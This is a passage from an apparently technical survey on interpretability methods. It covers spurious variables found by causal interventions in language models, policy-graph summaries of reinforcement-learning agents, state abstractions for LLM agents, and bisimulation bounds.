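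One experiment swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how far this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average. Above 100%, it prefers the wrong name, and a negative value means the swap strengthened its preference for the right one.

| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
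|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part is what the three most important reading heads don't read, and removing it barely changes the effect. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer doesn't help at all. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

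Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, so the direction would have failed a strict test. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so one that supplies half of the change would look important. On factual recall, the illusion was strong enough to change the answer in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Swaps along single MLP directions made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, and the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed.

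This may explain why ROME, which changes a fact in a language model by making a small edit to the weights of one MLP, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is often close to an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

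Wu and colleagues, among them the developers of DAS, published a reply in 2024. Sutter and colleagues summarise it as arguing that a direction can be faithful even if later layers ignore part of it. If an early layer writes a variable equally into two coordinates and later layers read only one of them, the direction that stores the variable is half disconnected but still the right one. Makelov and colleagues concede a similar point about their own example, in which rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction the faithful one. They add that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

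Wu and colleagues are right that a large disconnected part doesn't prove a direction false. But in the two-coordinate example, swapping only the connected coordinate would still have the full effect. In GPT-2 small, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% with that kind of swap, so their reply does not seem to refute the claim that the MLP direction is spurious.

### Parasite features

In 2026 Sutter and colleagues described a broader problem. They call a direction discriminative if it separates two classes of inputs, and steering if moving along it changes the output predictably. A parasite feature is a spurious variable that an alignment map creates by linking a discriminative direction to a steering direction that works independently of it. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant.

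Their made-up rule is that the gender of a sentence's subject sets the number of its verb, so "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent language model follows this rule, but a network can still appear to. Suppose the first coordinate of a layer's activations is −1 for men and 1 for women, and the second is −1 for one person and 1 for several. Later layers use only the second coordinate to choose the verb. They output "are" if it is above 0.5 and "is" if it is below −0.5. The activations are (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman".

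Let the map read the direction r = (1, 0) and write to w = (1, 1). Swapping the value from "woman" into "man" gives

h_new = (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

and the network writes "are". Swapping in the other direction gives (−1, −3), which produces "is". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the network never connects the two.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a link under three conditions.

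1. There is a steering direction, with one output beyond a threshold on one side and the other output beyond the same distance on the other side.
2. There is a discriminative direction that keeps the two classes apart.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the classes are compact and far enough apart.

The last condition guarantees that a suitable strength λ exists for the link. If the directions are perpendicular and w = (1, λ), it requires

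(largest steering value + threshold) / (2 × margin) < λ < gap / spread

The largest steering value is the greatest distance between any activation and zero along the steering direction, and the gap is the smallest distance between any activation and a threshold. The margin is the distance of each class from zero along the discriminative direction, and the spread is the largest difference within a class. If the values for gender range from 0.9 to 1.1 in size, the margin is 0.9 and the spread is 0.2. The largest steering value is 1, and the threshold and the gap are both 0.5. Any λ between 0.83 and 2.5 works. With a smaller λ, a swap might not change the verb to "are", and with a larger one, swapping between two women could change the verb.

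The proof shows that swaps between classes move the output to the required side and that swaps within a class leave it unchanged. A complete match also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers without any intervention, which holds for addition but not for the gender rule. Sentences like "The man next to the counter" have many grammatical continuations rather than one correct answer, so for the gender rule the researchers measured how much a swap changed the odds of each verb form.

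Rotations can also produce spurious matches. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify a weak signal, and the theorem for rotations requires the margin to exceed the largest steering value plus the threshold. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the margin is 0.9 and the sum is 1.5, and swapping along the diagonal would only move "man" to (0, 0). A network that represents gender more strongly than number could meet it.

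In the experiments, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation could make gender control the verb in Pythia-1B. This map rotates the activations, then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates. On a logarithmic scale where 2.5 means a twelvefold change in the odds, it scored up to 2.83 on the gender rule in Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 2.03 for rotations. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible map, scoring 2.53 against 2.46. Sutter and colleagues don't try to explain this result, but a rotation that makes gender control the verb probably picks out a parasite feature too.

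### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

The gender rule is harmless because nobody would propose it as an explanation. But researchers did propose the carry as a variable, and rotations had not located it well in Llama 3.1 8B. Using the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues got swaps at layer 20 to change the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. They then looked for signs that the match was spurious.

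The geometry of the two-dimensional plane that the map had found gave reason to doubt the match. The researchers moved test prompts to points throughout the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry and sums without one were separated along one diagonal, but both groups were in a region where the answer stays the same. Raising or lowering the answer by 10 required moving along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first. For comparison, the researchers made the same plot for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which Pythia-1B does use to choose a verb. In that plot, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

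Ablating the plane lowered Llama's accuracy on the additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. With random planes of the same size ablated instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% (± 0.13). If later layers got the carry from this plane, removing it should have made many tens digits wrong. So although the plane can control the answer, the model doesn't seem to need it. The drop is slightly larger than for random planes, so the plane may play a small role.

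This inference is weaker than it looks because networks can compensate for damage, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. If other parts of Llama recompute the carry or hold a second copy, accuracy could stay near 99% even when the model normally uses the ablated plane. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this. One could look for compensation by checking whether later components behave differently after the ablation.

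As a further control, the researchers trained maps for nonsense algorithms in which the carry adds or subtracts some other number, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Every version reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the answer because the ones digits sum to more than 9, so a high score for adding 10 is almost no evidence of how the model adds. The control doesn't prove that the original match is false, since the nonsense maps might also score well on a model that really used a carry. But together with the geometry and the ablation, it makes a parasite feature the most likely explanation.

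Llama may still have a carry variable that it stores somewhere else or, as Mueller and colleagues suggested, non-linearly.

### Several algorithms for one network

A genuine match may not be the only one. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it. Interpretability researchers call this non-identifiability.

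More than one algorithm can match the same network, and this is sometimes harmless. In the network for the equality task, one algorithm compares both pairs and then combines the results, while another compares only the left pair and does everything else in a single step. Both can be true of the network because the second describes the same computation in less detail. The problem is more serious when the algorithms make incompatible claims about which variables the network computes. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one of them is then weak evidence until someone has tested the others with the same kind of map.

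Sutter and colleagues point out that even if there were only one way to align an algorithm with a network, that alignment could still be parasitic.

### Simpler maps, new inputs and the path of the signal

Anyone choosing an alignment map has to weigh the risk of missing a variable against the risk of finding one that isn't there, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to do this. Researchers who train classifiers to read information from activations have the same problem and have never agreed on a solution.

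A practical compromise is to try several classes of map and compare their scores with the network's performance on the task. The largest Pythia model in the study did not begin to learn the task with two names until about step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage. The IIA for rotations rose roughly as the model improved and came close to perfect only at the end, which suggests that rotations detect something the model has learned. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

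Testing on new inputs is a good way to detect lookup tables, as the new names showed, but a poor way to detect the other kinds of spurious match. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, and it still had its effect. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B to make the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, swapping the topic still made the required sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. Parasite features generalise because the model really has both halves. It distinguishes concerts from breakfasts, and it has a direction that changes the sentiment it reports.

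Another check is whether a swap produces activations that occur on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes harmless departures from those activations, which affect only directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. This check would expose the swap in the three-unit network, whose result, (4, 1, 3), can never occur because h₂ is always 0. It would miss the swap in the gender example, because a different real input, "The women", would also produce the result (1, 1).

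The best evidence that a match is genuine comes from tracing how the network writes and reads the variable. Makelov and colleagues confirmed that the heads known to produce the signal write to the direction DAS found in GPT-2 small's residual stream. They also found that the direction to which the reading heads are most sensitive has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. A parasite feature would be unlikely to pass this test, because the part of the network that writes the discriminative direction has no normal connection to the part that reads the steering direction. But the test was possible only because other researchers had already identified the heads that write and read the signal.

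## Summarising an agent's behaviour by grouping states

An agent takes a sequence of actions, and one action often makes sense only in light of later ones. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on the hill to its right, but it can't gain enough speed by driving straight there. A trained agent drives back and forth until the car has enough momentum. An explanation of a single action might correctly attribute the agent's choice to accelerate left, away from the flag, to the car's position and speed, without showing that moving left helps the car climb the hill later.

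Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that explanations of single decisions give a human supervisor too little basis for trusting the agent as a whole. They propose summarising the whole policy as an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each edge gives an action and the probability that it leads to another group. A reader can follow the edges to predict what the agent will do, notice loops, and check which features don't affect its behaviour.

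### Building the graph

The method needs a trained policy, its value function, and a record of observed transitions, each with a state, the action taken there and the next state. The policy must always give the same action in the same state, and the features must be yes-or-no properties such as "holds the key".

1. Discard any transition whose action differs from the one the policy would now choose, since it may date from earlier in training. Sort the rest by action, which gives one group of states per action.
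2. Compute the importance of every feature in every group:

   I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

Here q₁ is the average value of the group's states that have the feature, q₀ is the average for those that don't, and p₁ and p₀ are the corresponding shares of the group.
3. Find the feature whose importance has the largest absolute value. If that value exceeds a tolerance ε, split the feature's group into states with and without it. Recompute the importances and repeat until no absolute value exceeds ε.
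4. For every pair of groups, set the transition probability to the share of transitions from the first group that lead to the second.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions and to the square of the number of features.

Ideally, two states would share a group only if the agent, starting from either one, would take each action with about the same probability at every later step. Checking this directly often takes too much computation, so Topin and Veloso compare the states' values instead, reasoning that states with similar values probably lead to similar outcomes. This can group states that lead to different actions. In a maze with two equally long routes to the exit, for example, states on different routes can have the same value even though the agent will make different turns.

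A feature's effects can also cancel out in the average. Suppose the value is −1 when two features are both present or both absent, and −3 when only one is present. If the four combinations are equally common, the average is −2 with or without either feature. Both features then have an importance of 0, so the algorithm never splits the group.

### A production example with four items

Topin and Veloso tested the method on artificial production tasks. In one, the agent has to make item 1 and can hold at most one of each item. Item 4 needs no ingredients. Making item 3 uses up item 4, and making item 1 or item 2 uses up items 3 and 4. The action that produces item 1 earns a reward of 0 and ends the task, while every other action earns −1. Before the task ends, the agent may or may not hold each of items 2, 3 and 4, which gives eight unfinished states.

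| Items held | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only 2 | Make 4 | −3 |
| 4, or 2 and 4 | Make 3 | −2 |
| 3, or 2 and 3 | Make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4, or 2, 3 and 4 | Make 1 | 0 |

Item 2 is useless, so the eight states reduce to four groups, one for each row. The agent always moves from each group to the next row, and a graph with these four nodes would predict its behaviour perfectly.

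The algorithm doesn't find these groups at the tolerance of 1 that Topin and Veloso use for such tasks. Suppose the record contains one transition from each state. Sorting by action puts the first and third rows together, because the agent makes item 4 in both. In this merged group, the average value is −3 without item 3 and −1 with it, and half of the states have it. The importance of item 3 is therefore

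| −3 − (−1) | · √(½ · ½) = 2 · ½ = 1

This doesn't exceed the tolerance, so the two rows stay merged. Half of the transitions from the merged group lead to states where the agent makes item 3, and half to states where it makes item 1. So the graph gives each next action a 50% chance, although the agent's next action is certain in each of the four states.

The errors multiply over a longer sequence. An agent that starts with nothing makes items 4, 3, 4 and 1, in that order, but the graph gives this sequence only a 25% probability. It gives a 50% probability to making item 4 and then item 1, which is impossible without item 3.

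The cause is the square root in the formula, which is at most ½, so the importance is at most half of the gap between the two averages. If only 10% of the states have the feature, the importance is 0.3 times the gap. Topin and Veloso, however, interpret the importance as the expected change in value when the feature is switched on or off, and they set the tolerance to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions. With a tolerance of 1, even a feature that changes the average value by 2 can never cause a split. Any tolerance below 1 would give the right four groups in this example.

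### Accuracy on larger tasks

The main experiments used random tasks with 15 items, which have 32,768 possible states. Topin and Veloso first checked whether the graph identified the features that matter in each state. Over 93% of the classifications were correct with transitions from only 10% of the unfinished states, and 98.7% were correct with transitions from 80%. These figures include features correctly classified as unimportant, so they are hard to judge without comparing them to a method that calls every feature unimportant. That method would also score well if most features are unimportant in most states.

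Topin and Veloso then used the graphs to predict actions several steps ahead. In tasks without randomness, the predictions were consistently correct, which is surprising given the four-item example. When chance determined whether production used up an ingredient, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased. They attribute the decline to the transition probabilities, which are averages over all the observed states in a group. The probabilities for a particular state may be quite different.

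The graphs stayed small even as the number of states grew from 32 to more than a billion. The number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items.

### Other ways to group states

These graphs are hard to read because their nodes have no verbal labels. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with descriptions that the user supplies, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right quickly".

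1. Record at most 500 steps of the agent's behaviour.
2. Cluster the states by their features, their values and the agent's actions. The clusters form a tree, which gives a coarser or finer grouping depending on the height at which one cuts it.
3. Choose the height with the lowest total of three terms: the error in the values that the graph implies, the unpredictability of the action within each group, and a penalty for the number of groups.
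4. Label each group with the descriptions that are true of a large enough share of its states.

The labels are chosen after the clustering, so a bad label makes the graph harder to read but doesn't change its predictions. A label can also be false for some states in its group.

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, object that explaining actions by means of groups is circular if the actions helped to define the groups. They also think that people have no intuitive grasp of state values. Their method groups states only by how much attention the policy pays to each feature. (This attention is a set of learned weights on the input features and has nothing to do with the attention heads of language models.) For each state s, the method learns a list g of numbers between 0 and 1 and uses it to blend the state with the start state s₀:

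ŝ = g · s + (1 − g) · s₀

Training adjusts g so that the policy chooses among actions in nearly the same way in ŝ as in s, while keeping g as small as possible and nearly identical for all states in a group. The policy doesn't change. If the weight for speed is close to 0, replacing the car's speed with its starting speed barely changes the policy's choice of action. The weights therefore depend on the chosen baseline. One group for Mountain Car has zero weight on both position and speed, but only because the policy behaves there as it does at the start.

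States in which an agent takes the same action can be hard to describe as a group. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) show this in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that crosses a grid of four rooms. The squares on which it moves in a given direction are scattered across the rooms. They instead group states that the agent is likely to pass between, and highlight the states in each group that lie on many of the paths out of it. The groups match the four rooms almost exactly, and the highlighted states are the doors. From this explanation, a reader can tell where the agent is heading, but not which way it will move from a particular square.

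*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) goes further towards explaining an agent's aims. The user proposes desires the agent may have, and the method uses the graph to measure how well the agent's behaviour fits them. A setting controls the trade-off between the reliability of the explanations and the overall interpretability of the agent's behaviour.

### Comparing the actions

The standard fidelity test for a policy summary measures the share of states in which the summary and the agent choose the same action. McCalmone and colleagues measured this over about 2,000 steps in each of five environments. *CAPS* performed about as well as or better than two older methods, except in a simple grid world where Topin and Veloso's method could memorise the right action for each state. *ReShap* (2026) still defines fidelity this way.

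A high score can be misleading for an agent that acts many times. If a summary gets 95% of actions right and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right 50 times in a row is about 8%.

The score also doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. In the production example, the graph with the merged group gets a perfect score because the algorithm sorted the states by action, but the graph's probabilities for what happens after the agent makes item 4 are wrong. Only a test of predictions at least one step ahead, like the one Topin and Veloso used on their larger tasks, would reveal the mistake.

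### Letting the summary act

Another test is to build a second agent that follows the summary and compare it with the original. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao did this for Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. They described each state with ten predicates, such as "pole falling left", and recorded how often the agent took each action in each combination of predicates. The second agent always took the action recorded most often for the current combination.

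At first the second agent often dropped the pole or ran off the track. The predicates could not describe a pole that leans but stays stable because the cart is moving. After the researchers added two predicates for this situation, the second agent succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the original agents. The test exposed a gap in the explanation that plausible answers to questions about the agent might not have revealed.

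The summary captured a strategy that succeeds about as often as the original agent's, but the two agents often behaved differently in individual runs, as Climent and colleagues acknowledge. Across runs from the same starting positions, the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26, and for the speed and rotation of the pole it was 0.55.

They also tried an agent that at each step chose randomly between the original's action and the summary's. It succeeded in 72.95% of runs, compared with 5.54% when the original's actions were mixed with random ones. So the summary's actions are compatible with the original's strategy, but the original could also have corrected some of the summary's mistakes.

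Bekkemoen and Langseth assigned a single action to each of their groups and used the groups in place of the policy. They repeated the test with other groupings, including one based on state values. The table shows the average reward over 100 runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Original policy | Groups by attention | Groups by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −114 | −133 | −200 |
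| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 9 |
| Acrobot | −73 | −96 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 306 | 338 | 14 |

Between 5 and 11 groups were enough to preserve most of the performance, although the researchers chose these numbers after seeing the results of several runs. The last column shows that values alone are a poor basis for grouping states. Topin and Veloso's algorithm avoids the worst of this problem by sorting states by action before using their values.

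In Swimmer, the attention groups received a higher reward than the policy they were supposed to explain, which counts as a discrepancy, as it did for the CLIP replacement models. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies a similar problem in methods that train a readable policy to imitate an agent. Many of these methods optimise for high reward but not for consistency with the original agent, so the paper adds a measure of fidelity to the training feedback.

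### What users learn from a summary

McCalmone and colleagues also tested whether people can use the graphs. They showed online workers a picture from Mountain Car, usually with a graph, and asked which node matched the picture and what the agent would do next. They revealed the answer to the first question before asking the second.

| Graph shown | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
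|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| *CAPS* | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract reports 80% for *CAPS* and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took the longest. Over all responses, the figures are 70% and 16%, still a large difference.

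The cause of the difference is less clear. The other two graphs had no verbal labels, so the study can't separate the benefit of better groups from the benefit of words. The researchers also selected the three pictures by hand, from a task they had chosen because the agent's behaviour is counterintuitive. With three possible actions, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the 3% accuracy without a graph means nearly everyone shared the same wrong expectation. A graph would probably help less where people's first guess is right.

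To test their method of grouping states, Luss and colleagues trained one agent to eat food in a small version of Pacman and another to hunt the ghost. They then asked people which agent an explanation described, so the correct answer was known from the agent's training. The 32 usable responses were significantly more accurate for explanations based on groups than for a visual form of decision rules. People answered "unclear" for fewer than 5% of the explanations based on groups, compared with more than 25% of those based on rules. Because the question concerned only the agent's general aim, these results don't show that people could predict its individual moves.

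Confidence is a weaker measure than correct predictions. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, a second study of *CAPS*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) let students ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. According to the abstract, at least 68.2% became more confident that they understood the agent, but the detailed results show that confidence rose for 21 of 44 students and fell for 8 in Mountain Car, and rose for 15 of 51 and fell for 10 in a grid world. People's preferences can also differ from their performance. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about a team of agents better with a new kind of summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it.

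### Retraining the agent to make it easier to explain

Another approach is to train an agent that is easier to summarise. *ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) starts from the observation that larger clusters of states go with more faithful graphs. To make the clusters larger, it trains the agent on an abstraction of the states, then groups the states so that all members of a cluster have the same action. Fidelity was up to 26.63% higher than with the best earlier method, users predicted actions 35.7% more accurately on average, and rewards remained competitive.

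The resulting graph explains the retrained agent. That is enough if the retrained agent is the one people will use, and a small loss of reward may be acceptable in exchange for a policy that someone can check. But an auditor who has to explain an agent already in use can't assume that a retrained agent works the same way, even if its rewards are competitive. The Cart Pole agents succeeded equally often but moved the cart quite differently. The auditor would have to compare the two agents' actions in the same states, and if the actions often differed, the graph would not explain the original agent.

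Retraining also complicates comparisons between methods. When fidelity rises after retraining, part of the gain may come from the agent becoming simpler rather than from a better method of summarising it. To separate the two effects, researchers could apply the same grouping method to the agent before and after retraining.

### Summaries of language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text and issues commands, so its situations aren't already described by a short list of features. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort the agent's actions, and what it observes after each one, into a small set of categories. An algorithm then arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, merges nodes, and estimates the transition probabilities. The result closely resembles an abstract policy graph, but its accuracy depends on both the categories and the merging. *A Context Engineering Framework for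 Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) similarly maps an agent's observations to abstract states and its written thoughts to abstract actions. Treating thoughts as actions is convenient, but what the model does may not match what it writes.

These agents also choose each action on the basis of the entire history of the task, which grows at every step. In November 2026, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, asked how much of that history an agent needs. They kept the agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, unchanged and replaced its history with a compact state. A short program updates this state after every step:

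new state = φ(old state, latest observation, last action)

All histories that lead to the same compact state form a group, and the agent has to treat them alike because its input no longer includes what distinguished them. GPT-5.6 Luna also proposes and revises the candidate programs φ. The search favours programs that produce short inputs, provided the agent keeps at least 90% of its original success rate on training tasks. The table shows results and the average number of input tokens per step on new household tasks (first three rows) and science tasks (last two).

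| Task | Success: full history | Success: compact state | Tokens: full history | Tokens: compact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 100% | 96% | 281 | 82 |
| Heat and place an object | 74% | 85% | 555 | 172 |
| Place two objects | 90% | 86% | 430 | 402 |
| Classification | 50% | 44% | 395 | 169 |
| Forces | 42% | 75% | 394 | 412 |

The largest reductions were 71% for the household tasks and 57% for the science tasks. Averaged over all ten kinds of task and three rounds of testing, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the compact state, a difference small enough to be chance. On the two-object and forces tasks, the search found little more than a list of recent events, which saved few tokens or none. The apparent gain on forces is probably noise, because the full-history agent's scores ranged from 42% to 92% across rounds.

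The programs are readable. The one for picking up and placing an object records the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target's location, what the agent is holding, and the phase of the task it has reached. Chittepu and colleagues describe such a program as a hypothesis about the information the agent needs.

Chittepu and colleagues' criterion tests only whether this information is enough for success. They also consider a stricter criterion, which adds up the differences between the two agents' action probabilities over all the steps of a task. They prove that the change in the success rate can't exceed this total, so an abstraction that preserves behaviour also preserves success. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent can succeed equally often by a different route. They deliberately allow this because many tasks have several solutions and a black-box model's behaviour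 is difficult to match.

That choice is reasonable for shortening the input, but it leaves open whether the program describes the original agent. Hiding parts of the compact state lowered success by up to 36.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that the agent uses those parts when it has no other information. It may rely on other clues when it has the full history. A direct test would compare the agent's next actions given the full history with its next actions given the compact state, at the same points in a task.

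## Proving that a grouping of states preserves behaviour

A summary of an agent can match every recorded run and still fail in a situation that none of the runs included. For some groupings of states, researchers can prove that the groups keep all the information needed to predict what happens next. The proofs assume that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

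### The definition of bisimulation

Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(G | s, a) the probability that the next state belongs to group G. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

for every action a and every group G. The second condition compares groups, so s₁ and s₂ can lead to different states as long as those states belong to the same group.

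If one agent starts in s₁, another starts in s₂, and both take the same sequence of actions, their first rewards are equal and they have the same chance of moving to each group. The states within each group also share their rewards and their chances of moving on, so the same argument applies to every later step. Every sequence of groups and rewards then has the same probability from either starting state. These conditions are therefore enough to replace each group with a single state and still predict rewards and movements between groups exactly.

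*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) describes a grid with 10 rows and 4 columns. The agent can move left, right or up, and earns a reward only at the top. The column never affects the reward or the next row, so grouping the states by row is a bisimulation and reduces the 40 states to 10.

### From the whole model to the best action

Bisimulation is the strictest of five kinds of grouping that Li, Walsh and Littman set out in 2006. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines each kind by the condition two states must meet to share a group. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, lists what each kind guarantees about finding the best policy in the smaller MDP, either by planning, which calculates the policy, or by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience.

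| What states in a group share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to other groups, for every action (bisimulation) | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
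| The best action and its value | Optimal policy | Optimal policy, but the estimates may never settle |
| The best action | Possibly a worse policy | Possibly a worse policy |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small world whose states consist of a position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, at a cost that depends on the current colour, but an optimal agent never needs it. A grouping by the values of all actions must keep the colour, because the colour affects the value of that action. A grouping by the best action and its value needs only the position, and a grouping by the best action alone needs only the horizontal coordinate.

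Grouping states by their best action alone can fail because that action can be worth more in some states than in others. Suppose an agent can go left to room A, with a reward of 0, or right to room B, with a reward of −1. In both rooms the best action is to open a box, which gives a reward of 2 in A and 10 in B. Ignoring discounting, the agent should go right, for a total of 9. If A and B are grouped, opening the box in the smaller MDP gives an average reward of 6 whichever way the agent went. Going left then appears to give a total of 6 and going right 5, so the policy computed from the smaller MDP goes left and gets a total of 2.

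### The network's policy instead of the best one

All these groupings are meant to help find a good policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes that researchers have hardly studied groupings for evaluating an existing policy. But an explanation has to describe the policy a network follows, which may be far from the best one. If a badly trained agent opens the box in room A and ignores it in room B, a grouping by the best action puts the two rooms together and hides this difference.

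Bisimulation can make the opposite mistake of separating states because of actions that the network never takes. In the world with the colours, it has to keep the colour, although an explanation of an optimal agent could leave it out. Policy-relative bisimulation avoids this by averaging over the actions of the policy π:

R_π(s) = sum over a of π(a | s) · R(s, a)

P_π(G | s) = sum over a of π(a | s) · P(G | s, a)

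States in the same group must then have the same R_π and, for every group G, the same P_π. As long as the agent follows π, these states have equal values, and the agent has the same chance of visiting each sequence of groups from any of them.

However, an agent doesn't necessarily take the same actions in every state of a group. In a symmetrical maze, it may turn left in one state and right in its mirror image, with the same consequences. Predicting actions also requires that π(a | s) is the same throughout the group and that the transition probabilities match for each action the policy uses. The groups can then be used to predict whole sequences of actions, and the probabilities in an abstract policy graph are exact for every state in a group instead of averages.

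These conditions also apply to features inside a network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats the activations at one layer as a state abstraction. If two states produce identical activations at that layer, the later layers give the same output for both, so the network's actions match. The environment may still respond to those actions differently in each state.

### Groupings that are only nearly right

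Exact matches are rare. When Abel and colleagues generated an MDP with 100 states at random, no two states had the same optimal action values, so an exact grouping could not merge any of them. They therefore let the states in a group differ slightly. If Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, their condition is

| Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a) | ≤ ε for every action a

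They prove that the best policy in the smaller MDP loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² of value in any state when applied to the original environment. The proof has three steps.

1. The smaller MDP averages over the members of each group, which causes an error of at most ε at each step. Later errors count for less because of the discount γ, so the total error in an action's value is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ).
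2. An error of this size can make the best action look worse than it is and another action look better. Choosing the wrong action once therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The policy can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted costs add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

The experiments used a discount of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, so no value could exceed 20. The bound is then 800ε, which reaches 20 when ε is 0.025. In one test problem, where a taxi delivers passengers, setting ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without loss of performance, although the bound allowed a loss of 16 to 20. Larger values of ε reduced performance. A taxi that can't distinguish the states it needs to may never deliver a passenger, and so receive no reward.

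Abel and colleagues also give a bound for an approximate bisimulation, in which rewards and the probabilities of moving to each group differ by at most ε. With N states in the original environment, the loss is at most

2ε · (1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

For 100 states and a discount of 0.95, this bound gives no information unless ε is below about 0.000013. Two further bounds cover states whose action values are similar in relative terms. The proof of one replaces eˣ with 1 + x, which is accurate only for small x, but x can reach 20 here. The final bound omits the resulting error, so it isn't reliable.

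All of these bounds limit how much reward a new agent loses by planning with the groups, but not how often the groups would give wrong predictions about an existing network.

### A distance between states

Instead of fixing a tolerance in advance, one can measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use a distance that depends on the policy:

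d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − γ) · | R_π(s₁) − R_π(s₂) | + γ · W(s₁, s₂)

W(s₁, s₂) compares the probabilities of the next states. It is the lowest cost of turning one set of probabilities into the other, when moving a unit of probability between two states costs the distance d between them. The distance therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution. It is zero exactly when a policy-relative bisimulation could put the two states in the same group. It also limits the difference in value:

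| V_π(s₁) − V_π(s₂) | ≤ d(s₁, s₂) / (1 − γ)

Suppose the discount is 0.9, and two states give rewards of 0.5 and 0.3 before leading to the same next state. Their distance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so their values differ by at most 0.2, which is exactly the difference in reward. If two earlier states give equal rewards and each leads with certainty to a different one of these states, their distance is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and their values differ by at most 0.18, because a difference in reward counts for less the further ahead it lies.

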